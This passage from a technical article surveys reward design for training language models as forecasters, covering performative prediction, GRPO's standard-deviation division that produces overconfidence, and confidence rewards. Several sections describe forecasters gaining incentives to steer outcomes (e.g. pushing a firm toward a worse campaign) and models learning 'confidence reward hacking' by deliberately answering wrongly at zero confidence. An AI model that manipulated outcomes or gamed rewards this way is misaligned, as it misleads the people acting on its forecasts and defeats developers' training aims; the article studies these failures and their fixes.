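If the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, $q$ is fixed and the forecaster can only reduce the inaccuracy. In this example, the forecast does affect $q$, and the two terms add up to $0.3 - 0.1p$, so the expected loss falls as the report rises. A report of 100% therefore gives the lowest expected loss, even though the startup then fails one time in five.

A forecaster whose predictions influence the outcome can also gain a stake in it. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the prediction and decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the formula used for the depositors' response, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, meaning that publishing any of them makes a run exactly as likely as forecast. But announcing that a run is certain gives the lowest expected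 Brier loss, even though it makes a run only about 95% likely.

Sometimes no honest forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues give the example of policy makers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. If distancing always prevents the cases and they always occur without it, every forecast is wrong.

### When honesty is still optimal

A self-consistent report of 0% or 100% has zero Brier loss, so it is optimal. Between those extremes, a self-consistent report on a yes/no question can be optimal under a smooth score only if small changes in the report don't affect the outcome's probability there, or if the convex curve behind the score is flat at that point. For the Brier score, the curve is flat only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the form of the influence varies at random in a reasonably smooth way, the chance of such a coincidence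 is zero.

But the departure from honesty can be small. For the Brier score on a yes/no question, the gap between the best report and the resulting probability is at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. Suppose the startup's chance is $0.48 + 0.2p$, so the self-consistent report is again 60%. The best report is then about 63%, which leads to a 61% chance of success. Reporting 63% instead of 60% lowers the expected loss by only 0.0007, which a forecaster learning from a few noisy outcomes would be unlikely to notice.

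Choosing another proper score can reduce the gap further. For yes/no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the influence has a known limit, some proper score makes the best report as close to honest as desired. That score must penalize the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others, for example more near 67% than near 50%. A model trained on it might learn very little in the region where penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee an arbitrarily small gap.

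### Removing the reward for influence

If a forecast influences the outcome through a decision, the user can ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. The Covid-19 forecaster could then correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. This removes one incentive but can create another, as Boeken and colleagues show with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm. Suppose a firm will run whichever of two marketing campaigns has the higher forecast. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second has 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the firm runs the first campaign and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster says 20% for the first, the firm runs the second, worse campaign and the expected loss falls to 0.19. The false forecast is never tested because the firm doesn't run the first campaign.

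*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes asking at least two forecasters and rewarding each with their score minus the average of their rivals' scores, the same comparison that the contest lottery uses. Steering the firm toward a predictable campaign raises every forecaster's score, so the subtraction cancels the gain. Hudson proves that the firm can then identify its preferred action, but the proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

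Hudson also trained small neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the gradient included the effect of each forecast on the user's choice. Ordinary training made the networks more accurate about the actions the user chose but less accurate across all eight actions, and the user's results stopped improving. With the relative score, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving. Training with the relative score also removed manipulation that a network had already learned.

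Another approach is to score only the inaccuracy. In the startup table, reporting 60% would then have a loss of 0, and reporting 100% a loss of 0.04. Nobody observes the resulting probability, but Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the squared inaccuracy without bias from two or more independent outcomes under the same forecast. This could work for a forecast that applies to many similar cases, but not for a question that resolves only once. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation.

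### Models trained on past questions, and models in use

A model that trains on resolved questions can't influence their outcomes, which were settled before it produced any rollouts. Risk aversion isn't a problem either, since policy gradient training increases the average reward, but it would become one if the designer applied a nonlinear function to the reward, such as squaring it.

Whether it is safe to compare rollouts with one another depends on how they are compared. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, keeps the honest report optimal for the same reason as in the lottery. Rewarding only the best rollout would turn each group into a contest. Of the four rollouts that reported 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on the shipping question, the 80% report would win if the product shipped in time and the 20% report would win if it didn't, so the honest 40% report would never win. Dividing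 by the spread of the group's rewards, as the original GRPO also does, is risky because the spread depends on the outcome, like the sum of scores that stops the lottery from rewarding honesty.

Forecasts could influence the outcomes they are scored on if developers trained a model on open questions while people acted on its forecasts. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, the result would then depend on the training algorithm. An algorithm that takes each outcome as given and adjusts the report to fit it tends toward self-consistent reports. A policy gradient reinforces whatever led to a high score, including influence on the outcome, so it could push the startup forecast toward 100%. GRPO is a policy gradient method, but it may weaken this effect because it compares rollouts within a group. If every rollout is scored on the same outcome, a more predictable outcome raises all their rewards,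 and subtracting the group's average removes most of the gain. This is an inference from Hudson's argument, since Hudson's experiments did not use GRPO.

Training on past questions also doesn't determine what a model will do once people act on its forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a model trained only to match historical outcomes might never learn to consider its own influence, and might therefore give self-consistent reports. Hudson points out that a model could instead generalise toward using its influence, especially if it searches for the report with the best expected score. Developers could also select for influence by accident. If they repeatedly kept whichever model scored best on live questions, they would favour models whose forecasts made events easier to predict, even if no training step had rewarded that effect.

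## Yes/no forecasters trained on the Brier score, and the algorithm step that distorted them

Several groups have trained language models on resolved questions with the Brier score as the reward, and the forecasts improved. Some of the models also became far too confident, because one step in the training algorithm changed which reported probability received the highest reward on average.

### A small model on prediction-market questions

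In their 2025 Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues used a language model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even then. They trained some versions on 100,000 machine-written questions in addition to the 10,000 resolved contracts. The reward was the negative Brier score, and an answer with no readable probability received the worst possible reward, −1.

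They compared four training methods. Standard GRPO divides each rollout's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and modified GRPO skips the division. ReMax subtracts a learned estimate of the reward, also without dividing. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one better than the other. After training on the 10,000 contracts, the models had Brier scores on about 3,300 later questions of 0.197 with ReMax, 0.205 with DPO, 0.206 with modified GRPO and 0.210 with standard GRPO, compared with 0.214 for the untrained model.

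The two versions of GRPO had similar scores but very different forecasts. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% were that extreme. Extreme forecasts are fine when the evidence justifies them, but in one answer the model expressed doubt and still claimed certainty, writing "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". The Brier score penalises such exaggeration only lightly.

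With modified GRPO, some answers instead switched between English and Chinese or broke into ungrammatical fragments. For the larger runs, Turtel and colleagues therefore deducted reward for nonsense, foreign-language passages and missing explanations. The table gives results from an early version of their paper, with both trained models using all 110,000 questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
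|---|---|---|
| Polymarket prices | **0.162** | 0.043 |
| ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.193 | **0.042** |
| Modified GRPO | 0.197 | 0.050 |
| OpenAI's o1, then a leading model | 0.197 | 0.090 |
| Untrained model | 0.214 | 0.118 |

The averaged ReMax forecasts were as well calibrated as the market's prices, but their Brier score was much worse because they did less to separate likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration only requires that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, which Brier's unskilled weather forecaster achieved by always forecasting 30%.

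The model still had some information the market lacked. In a trading simulation in the paper's November 2025 version, trading on the averaged forecasts made a \$52 profit on \$433 of bets. Almost all of the profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the market was highly confident, betting against it did no better than chance.

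### Larger models with the same reward

Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a similar experiment from March 2026 with a much larger model. Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions that asked whether an event would occur before a given date. Search agents gathered evidence for each question in advance. The model then described several scenarios for when the event would next happen and gave each a weight, and a program calculated the probability from the combined distribution.

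The test questions came from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which uses a rescaled log score. If $q$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, the score is

$$100\,(1+\log_2 q)$$

so that 50% scores 0 and a correct claim of certainty scores 100. Training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models that Mantic tested. In terms of probabilities, the geometric mean of $q$ rose from about 65% to 69%. Always answering 18.8%, the share of yes outcomes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

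A version without the research and scenario tools gained only 3 points from training and never reached the untrained full system's score, so good evidence helped more than training did. The test also has a weakness, because the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that includes the tournament. The model may therefore have learned facts in training that helped it on the test. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by training only on questions that resolved before the earliest test question.

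Mantic chose the Brier score as the reward because it trained more stably than the log score. Both are strictly proper, but only the Brier score is bounded, which Thinking Machines Lab suggests makes updates less noisy. The model also improved on a log score, although it was not trained on it.

Thinking Machines Lab has since published a smaller training recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, which uses newer models and 1,024 training questions. On 256 later questions, the Brier score fell from 0.20 to 0.17 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 0.20 to 0.15 for GLM-5.3. Always answering with the share of yes outcomes in the training data scored 0.23. Progress was uneven, and after 48 of the 128 training steps GLM-5.3 had lost most of its early gain.

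### Why dividing by the spread changes the best report

Mantic, like Turtel and colleagues in their modified version, left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$ for the $G$ rollouts on a question, the two versions of the advantage are

$$A_i = R_i - \bar R \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_i^{\text{std}} = \frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R+\epsilon}$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

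Subtracting the average is harmless because it doesn't change the direction of the expected update. It only multiplies the update's size by $1-1/G$, which is 3/4 for four rollouts, because each rollout's own reward is part of the average.

Dividing by the standard deviation is meant to keep updates at a similar size from one question to the next. This works well in mathematics, where a given answer is always right or always wrong. A forecasting question can resolve either way, and the spread of the rewards depends on which way it resolves. Suppose the delayed product has a 40% chance of shipping within three months, and four rollouts report 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. If it ships in time, the Brier rewards run from −0.64 to −0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.146. If it doesn't, they run from −0.04 to −0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.079. The algorithm therefore divides the advantages by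 almost twice as much when the product ships in time.

| Report | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.025 | +0.16 |
| 30% | +0.005 | **+0.19** |
| 40% | **+0.015** | +0.02 |
| 50% | +0.005 | −0.37 |

The honest report has the highest average advantage without the division, but with it a report of 30% has the highest, and even 20% has a much higher one than 40%. The division reduces the weight of the outcome that lowers the average advantage of low reports.

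Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, derived an approximate formula for this effect. Let $p$ be the true probability of yes, and let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ be the spreads of the rewards when the answer is yes and when it is no. The division replaces the weights $p$ and $1-p$ with

$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1+\epsilon} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1-p}{\sigma_0+\epsilon}$$

and the reward then favours the probability that these new weights imply. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the spreads are 0.1 for yes and 0.3 for no. The weights are $0.7/0.1 = 7$ and $0.3/0.3 = 1$. Rescaled to total 100%, they are 87.5% and 12.5%, so the model learns to report 87.5% for an event that it should put at 70%. Spreads of that size are realistic. They are roughly what the log score produces when the rollouts cluster around 75% with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points.

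The distortion feeds on itself. When all the rollouts report values close to some number $r$, a small change in the report changes the Brier reward in proportion to $1-r$ if the answer is yes and to $r$ if it is no. The two spreads are therefore in the ratio $1-r$ to $r$, and if $\epsilon$ is negligible, the favoured probability $\tilde q$ satisfies

$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{r}{1-r}$$

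If the rollouts start near an honest 70%, the favoured report is 84%. Once they reach 84%, the favoured report is 93%, and so on. It stops moving only when the event has exactly a 50% chance. If the event is likelier than that, the favoured report is always above the current reports, and if the event is less likely, it is always below them. The same formula holds for the log score and other smooth proper scores, because the slopes of the two losses must have the ratio in Jolliffe and Stephenson's test.

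When a group's reports are spread evenly around 50%, like the four rollouts of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in the earlier example, its rewards have the same spread whether the outcome is yes or no, so the division does no harm. A model can therefore train well at first and become distorted only when its forecasts start to move away from 50%.

### Overconfidence in two experiments

Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect on 10,000 simulated yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with its own known, fixed chance of yes. In place of a language model, they used a simple table to select one of 99 reports, from 1% to 99%, for each category. The reward was the log score.

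With standard GRPO, the model learned to report 1% for every category with a chance below one half and 99% for every category with a chance above it. The comparison also included GRPO without the division and two other algorithms that don't divide. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second model to estimate the expected reward, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward.

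They then trained Qwen3-4B, a real language model, on the results of a gene experiment. Each question asked whether reducing the activity of one gene in human cells would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. The test set contained genes the model had not trained on.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulated | Accuracy, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
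| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | **0.002** | 75% | **0.036** | 68% |
| RLOO | **0.002** | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here is the share of questions on which the model put more than 50% on the right answer. It hardly changes, because the division pushes a 70% forecast toward 100% and a 30% forecast toward 0%, which leaves both on the same side of 50%. Anyone who monitored only accuracy during training would have missed the problem.

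The distortion is also hard to correct afterwards. If a model reports 70% for events that happen 60% of the time, a user can adjust for it. But in the simulation, the model reported 99% for both a category with a 55% chance and one with a 95% chance, so no adjustment to the reports could separate them. The chance that a randomly chosen question that resolved yes gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that resolved no, a standard measure of ranking, fell from 0.82 to 0.75.

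The gene result somewhat overstates the distortion a careful developer would see. The standard GRPO model's reward on validation questions began falling early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the same late step as the others because they wanted to know where it would end up. Stopping earlier would have given a less distorted model. They also tested these algorithms' limit on how much a single batch of rollouts can change the probability of an answer. Even a very strict limit barely affected calibration.

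### More than two outcomes

Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes in their AlphaBet paper of October 2026. If $q_k$ is the probability of outcome $k$ given the evidence, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when $k$ happens, the favoured report is

$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)}$$

This is exact in the limit of very large groups when all rollouts have the same evidence. The favoured report equals the true distribution only if all the spreads are equal. Since the spreads change as the model's reports change, standard GRPO has no fixed target throughout training.

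Bereket and Leskovec had observed only overconfidence, but Ye and colleagues note that the division can also flatten a forecast. It always sharpens the forecast if likelier outcomes have smaller spreads. If the spreads in the 70/30 example are reversed, so that yes has 0.3 and no has 0.1, the weights become 2.33 and 3, and the favoured report for yes falls to 44%. The spreads can be reversed in this way when the model's current reports are on the wrong side of 50%. If the reports cluster around 20% for an event with a 70% chance, a yes produces the larger spread, and the division reduces the weight of the outcome that would have corrected them. With three outcomes, the division can also change their order. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% with spreads of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 become 38%, 46% and 15%.

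Ye and colleagues also show why changing the reward can't easily fix the problem. Multiplying all the rewards for one outcome by a constant multiplies their spread by the same constant, so dividing by the spread cancels it. For example, weighting squared errors four times as heavily when the event happens raises the best report for a 70% belief to about 90%. But after the division, the advantages are the same as under the ordinary Brier score, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, so the algorithm can't train the model toward both best reports.

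To measure the effect in practice, they trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, with and without the division. The model searched a dated news archive for evidence, and the test covered 230 Polymarket events, most with more than two outcomes. The Brier scores use Brier's original formula and can range from 0 to 2.

| Reward and algorithm | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
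|---|---|---|
| Brier reward, with division | 0.763 | −2.01 |
| Brier reward, without division | **0.673** | **−1.52** |
| Log reward, with division | 0.779 | −2.13 |
| Log reward, without division | 0.687 | −1.54 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division appears to have been worse than no training. Some of the gap under the Brier reward comes from formatting, since 121 of the 3,188 forecasts with the division were unreadable, compared with 3 without it. The gap remained significant when Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts readable in both versions. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

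Murphy's 1973 method splits the Brier score into three parts: reliability, which measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies; resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't; and the inherent uncertainty of the questions. By this breakdown, most of the damage was in reliability. The forecasts were too sharp, as in the yes/no experiments, so the flattening that the theory allows was not the main effect here.

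Their main model trained for longer, without the division, and reached a Brier score of 0.626. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model with the same search tools, scored 0.624. To separate the effect of finding better articles from the effect of reporting better probabilities, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and gave both sets to several models. The trained model's articles improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. When both models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. It also scored 0.035 better with no articles, so much of what it learned was how to state probabilities when it has little information.

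### Penalties for leaving the reference model

Many training set-ups penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions over answers. It helps keep the text readable, but it also adds a second objective, and the report that best balances the two objectives is generally not the honest one.

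If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(r)$ is the probability that the reference model reports $r$, and $\bar R(r)$ is the expected reward for that report, the best policy reports $r$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(r)\,e^{\bar R(r)/\beta}$$

Suppose the evidence supports 90%, but the reference model's reports follow a bell curve around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Under the Brier reward, the best policy's reports average 82% with $\beta = 0.005$ and 88% with $\beta = 0.001$. The penalty pulls reports toward those the reference model usually gives, so it pulls them toward 50% if that model was underconfident and toward 0% or 100% if it was overconfident.

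A small penalty for moving away from the reference model seems to do little harm in practice. Bereket and Leskovec used a coefficient of 0.001 in the gene experiment and still got well-calibrated forecasts from every algorithm that didn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. The 2025 Polymarket study used 0.005, but it repeatedly reset the reference model to the current model, so the penalty mainly limited how fast the model changed. Ye and colleagues set the coefficient to zero. Turtel and colleagues also dropped the penalty when they later compared five proper scores, because they wanted the score alone to determine the reward.

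Penalties for bad formatting are less of a concern. Ye and colleagues prove that these penalties leave the best forecasts unchanged as long as some forecaster can report optimally and pass every format check. An honest forecaster can avoid them completely, but it will be penalized for differing from a reference model that is wrong.

### Clipping the log score

A training program can't use an infinite log loss, so a common solution is to set a minimum probability. Ye and colleagues replaced any probability below 0.001 with 0.001 before taking the logarithm, which limits the loss to 6.9.

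They show that the floor makes the score improper. Suppose an event has a 0.05% chance. The forecaster does better by reporting zero than by reporting 0.05%. If the event happens, both reports get the same score, because the floor applies to both. If it doesn't happen, reporting zero gets a perfect score instead of a nearly perfect one.

On a yes/no question, zero has the best expected score for any belief below about 2.7 times the floor. With a floor of 0.001, this affects beliefs below about 0.27%, which few users would notice. With a floor of 0.01, it affects beliefs below about 2.7%, so a model could learn to report a 2% risk as zero. The Brier score needs no floor, and for scores that do, limiting the reports themselves is safer. If the model can only answer between 1% and 99%, as in the experiments of Bereket and Leskovec, the best report for a very unlikely event is 1%.

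### One noisy outcome per question

Even when the reward and the algorithm both favour honest forecasts, a model learns from outcomes that depend partly on luck. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and one rollout reports 70% while another reports 80%. The 80% report earns a Brier reward 0.05 higher if the event happens and 0.15 lower if it doesn't. The honest report is ahead by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. After 84 such questions, the exaggerated report still has roughly a one-in-six chance of being ahead in total reward.

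Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to estimate, at each play of an American football game, the probability that a given team would win. Rewarding the model with the Brier score against the final result made its calibration worse. They attribute this partly to the noise in a single game's result, which meant that the updates pulled the model toward whatever had happened, and partly to the updates making the model's reasoning incoherent.

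They removed the noise by replacing the final result with an empirical win rate, the share of past games that teams won from a similar position. If that rate is 70%, the model's reward for reporting $r$ is $-(r-0.7)^2$, so an honest report of 70% always scores 0.01 higher than a report of 80%. To protect the reasoning, they either had the model answer directly or used a gradient mask, which restricts the update to the final answer. The model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market.

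This solution requires many similar past cases. Football has thousands of games with comparable scores and times remaining, but no such record exists for whether a government will suspend a particular tariff. Where there is such a record, a language model may be unnecessary. Singh and colleagues found that a simple table of win rates matched their trained model's Brier score.

Their finding that training on single outcomes fails seems to conflict with the success of Mantic and of Turtel and colleagues, who trained only on single outcomes. One likely reason for the difference is that all the plays in a football game share one result, so a large set of plays contains far fewer independent outcomes than plays. Reusing an outcome can still help if the evidence changes enough between forecasts. Ye and colleagues scored forecasts from several dates against the same outcome and got a Brier score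 of 0.626, compared with 0.668 when they used only one date per event.

The damage to reasoning may be more general, since every update acts on a rollout's whole text. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a model on a single outcome can teach it to rationalise outcomes.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, isolated the effect of noise using arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model was rewarded for getting close to the correct answer. Another model's reward depended on a single random draw, with the correct answer as its percentage chance. The model trained on random draws did nearly as well as the first in one run, but in another run with different draws it did little better than a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

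Levy therefore used Polymarket prices as the target for real events. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then matched the prices more closely than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Prices are less noisy than outcomes and are available before a question resolves, but a model trained on them scores best by reporting the price it expects the market to set. If the market is systematically wrong about some kind of event, the model scores better by repeating the error.

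## Rewarding an answer and its confidence together

For a question such as "Will the product ship within three months?", the forecaster only has to give a probability. For an open question such as "Who will become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025?", the forecaster has to give both a name and the probability that it is right. Nobody can list all the possible answers in advance, so models usually give one answer and one probability instead of a full distribution. The model therefore chooses which answer its confidence refers to, which gives it a new way to raise its score. It can pick an answer whose correctness is easy to predict, including one that is certainly wrong.

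### Correctness alone

The usual reward for training models to reason is the exact-match reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The answer most likely to be right therefore earns the highest expected reward. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

A wrong guess also loses no points, so a guess with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason language models hallucinate, or state falsehoods as if they were facts. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a good test-taker instead of an honest communicator. Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold $t$, deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, and giving no points for abstaining. At a threshold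 of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with a 75% chance of being right earns $0.75 - 0.25\times 3 = 0$ on average. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above the threshold.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how rewarding a model only for correct answers affects its stated confidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, then asked it how confident it was. It was right 63% of the time, but almost all its stated confidences were between 90% and 100%. Its calibration error was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time.

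A model like this can look well calibrated by accident. On CommonsenseQA, a set of easier questions, it was right about 90% of the time, so its usual confidence matched its accuracy.

### Subtracting the answer's own probability

If the possible answers form a fixed list, a small change to the correctness reward makes the model's probabilities honest. Suppose the model gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$. It samples one answer and receives the reward $c_a - p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Averaged over the answers the model might sample, the policy gradient is

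$$\sum_a (c_a-p_a)\,p_a\nabla\log p_a = -\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_a (c_a-p_a)^2$$

The two sides are equal because $p_a\nabla\log p_a = \nabla p_a$. The sum on the right is Brier's original score, so the average update lowers the Brier score even though each reward depends on only one sampled answer.

Suppose answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. If the model samples A 90% of the time, the average reward is $0.7-0.9=-0.2$ for A and $0.3-0.1=+0.2$ for B, so the update shifts probability from A to B. When the model samples A 70% of the time and B 30%, both average rewards are zero and the probabilities stay the same. With the correctness reward alone, the average reward is always 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so training keeps raising A's probability until the model never answers B.

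*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for small models that make routine choices, such as which legal office should handle a letter from a court. The paper credits the observation to the developer of an open imitation of a commercial system. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues don't use the method because they know the right answer for each training case and can compute the full Brier score directly, without the noise of sampling. Sampling is necessary when the outcome reveals only whether the chosen answer was right. For example, sending a letter to one office may reveal that the office was wrong, but not which office was right.

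The method also requires knowing $p_a$. A model that picks from a list outputs it directly, but a language model that reasons first can reach the same answer through countless texts, and $p_a$ is the total probability of those texts. It is easier to have the model state a confidence and score that.

### Adding the Brier score

Damani and colleagues do this with a method they call Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons, gives an answer, writes an analysis of what might be wrong with it and finishes with a confidence $q$. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

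$$c-(q-c)^2$$

A right answer therefore earns $1-(1-q)^2$, and a wrong one loses $q^2$.

It isn't obvious that this reward favours good answers, since the Brier term is easiest to satisfy with an answer that is certainly wrong. To check, suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The confidence affects only the Brier term, which is proper, so the best confidence is $q=p$. The expected Brier loss is then $p(1-p)$, and the expected reward is

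$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual chance.

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each so the model had to notice missing evidence. The test questions kept all their relevant paragraphs. Training used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. "Ranking" in the table is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

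| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | **63.0%** | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | **0.03** | **0.69** | **0.21** |

RLCR lost almost no accuracy and removed most of the calibration error. On mathematics problems, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost the same accuracy. The size of the reduction depends on the starting model. With Qwen3-8B, a newer model, calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

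Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error rose only to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained model to write an analysis reduced its error only to 0.34.

The confidences also came close to forming a probability distribution. If a model answers the same question several times and names different people, at most one of them can be right, so its confidences in the different names should add up to at most 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals clustered around 100%. On unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, but less so than after correctness-only training.

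### When a wrong answer pays better

Replacing the Brier score with the log score breaks the incentive to answer well. The best confidence is still $q=p$, but the expected reward becomes

$$p+p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

An answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of $0.5-0.69=-0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns exactly 0, because that confidence is accurate. The model therefore gets a higher reward for answering wrongly on purpose than for trying to answer correctly.

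The table shows the expected reward for an honestly reported confidence. A deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus twice Brier | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
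| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model scores better by giving up (stating an answer it knows is wrong, with 0% confidence) than by giving any answer it is unsure of. The startup forecaster had the same incentive to push the outcome toward certainty, but here the model controls the outcome by choosing its answer. Adding a reward for correctness removes this incentive as long as the Brier term isn't weighted too heavily. If the Brier term has twice the weight of the correctness reward, giving up still scores better than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right. With the log score at equal weight, that threshold is about 65%.

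Damani and colleagues confirmed that models can learn this. They built a game in which the model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, predicts the next draw and states its confidence. It may also answer −1, which is never right. With the Brier score, the model learned to predict and was right 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. With the log score, it answered −1 with zero confidence almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration but zero accuracy.

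The log score caused no such collapse on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5%, only slightly below RLCR's. But the test included all the relevant paragraphs, so it was unlikely to reveal a model that gives up when evidence is missing.

### Which rewards are safe

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking, and they work out which rewards prevent it. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. RLCR has $f(c)=1-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c)=-c^2$. A model that states an honest confidence $p$ expects

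$$V(p)=p\,f(p)+(1-p)\,g(p)$$

and the slope of this is

$$V'(p)=f(p)-g(p)+\big[p\,f'(p)+(1-p)\,g'(p)\big]$$

If the honest report is the best one, the bracket is zero by the first-order condition, leaving the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong at the same confidence. Better answers are therefore rewarded as long as a right answer never scores less than a wrong one.

Tan and colleagues turn this into three conditions that together are necessary and sufficient for honesty and best effort to be optimal, though other strategies might tie with them:

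- The ratios $f'(c)/(c-1)$ and $g'(c)/c$ are equal at every confidence, which is Jolliffe and Stephenson's test for a proper score in another form.
- Their common value is never positive, so more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises the reward for a wrong one.
- As the confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

If the common value is always negative, every other strategy does strictly worse. RLCR passes the strict version. The correctness reward passes only the weaker one, because it doesn't depend on the confidence the model states. The log score fails the last condition, because a right answer with almost no confidence gets a very large penalty. Doubling the Brier term also fails it, because at zero confidence a right answer then scores $1-2=-1$ and a wrong one scores 0.

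To see whether models exploit unsafe rewards on ordinary datasets, Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. The table gives the model's accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | **42.5%** | **21.0%** |
| Correctness plus Brier | **63.2%** | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
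| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

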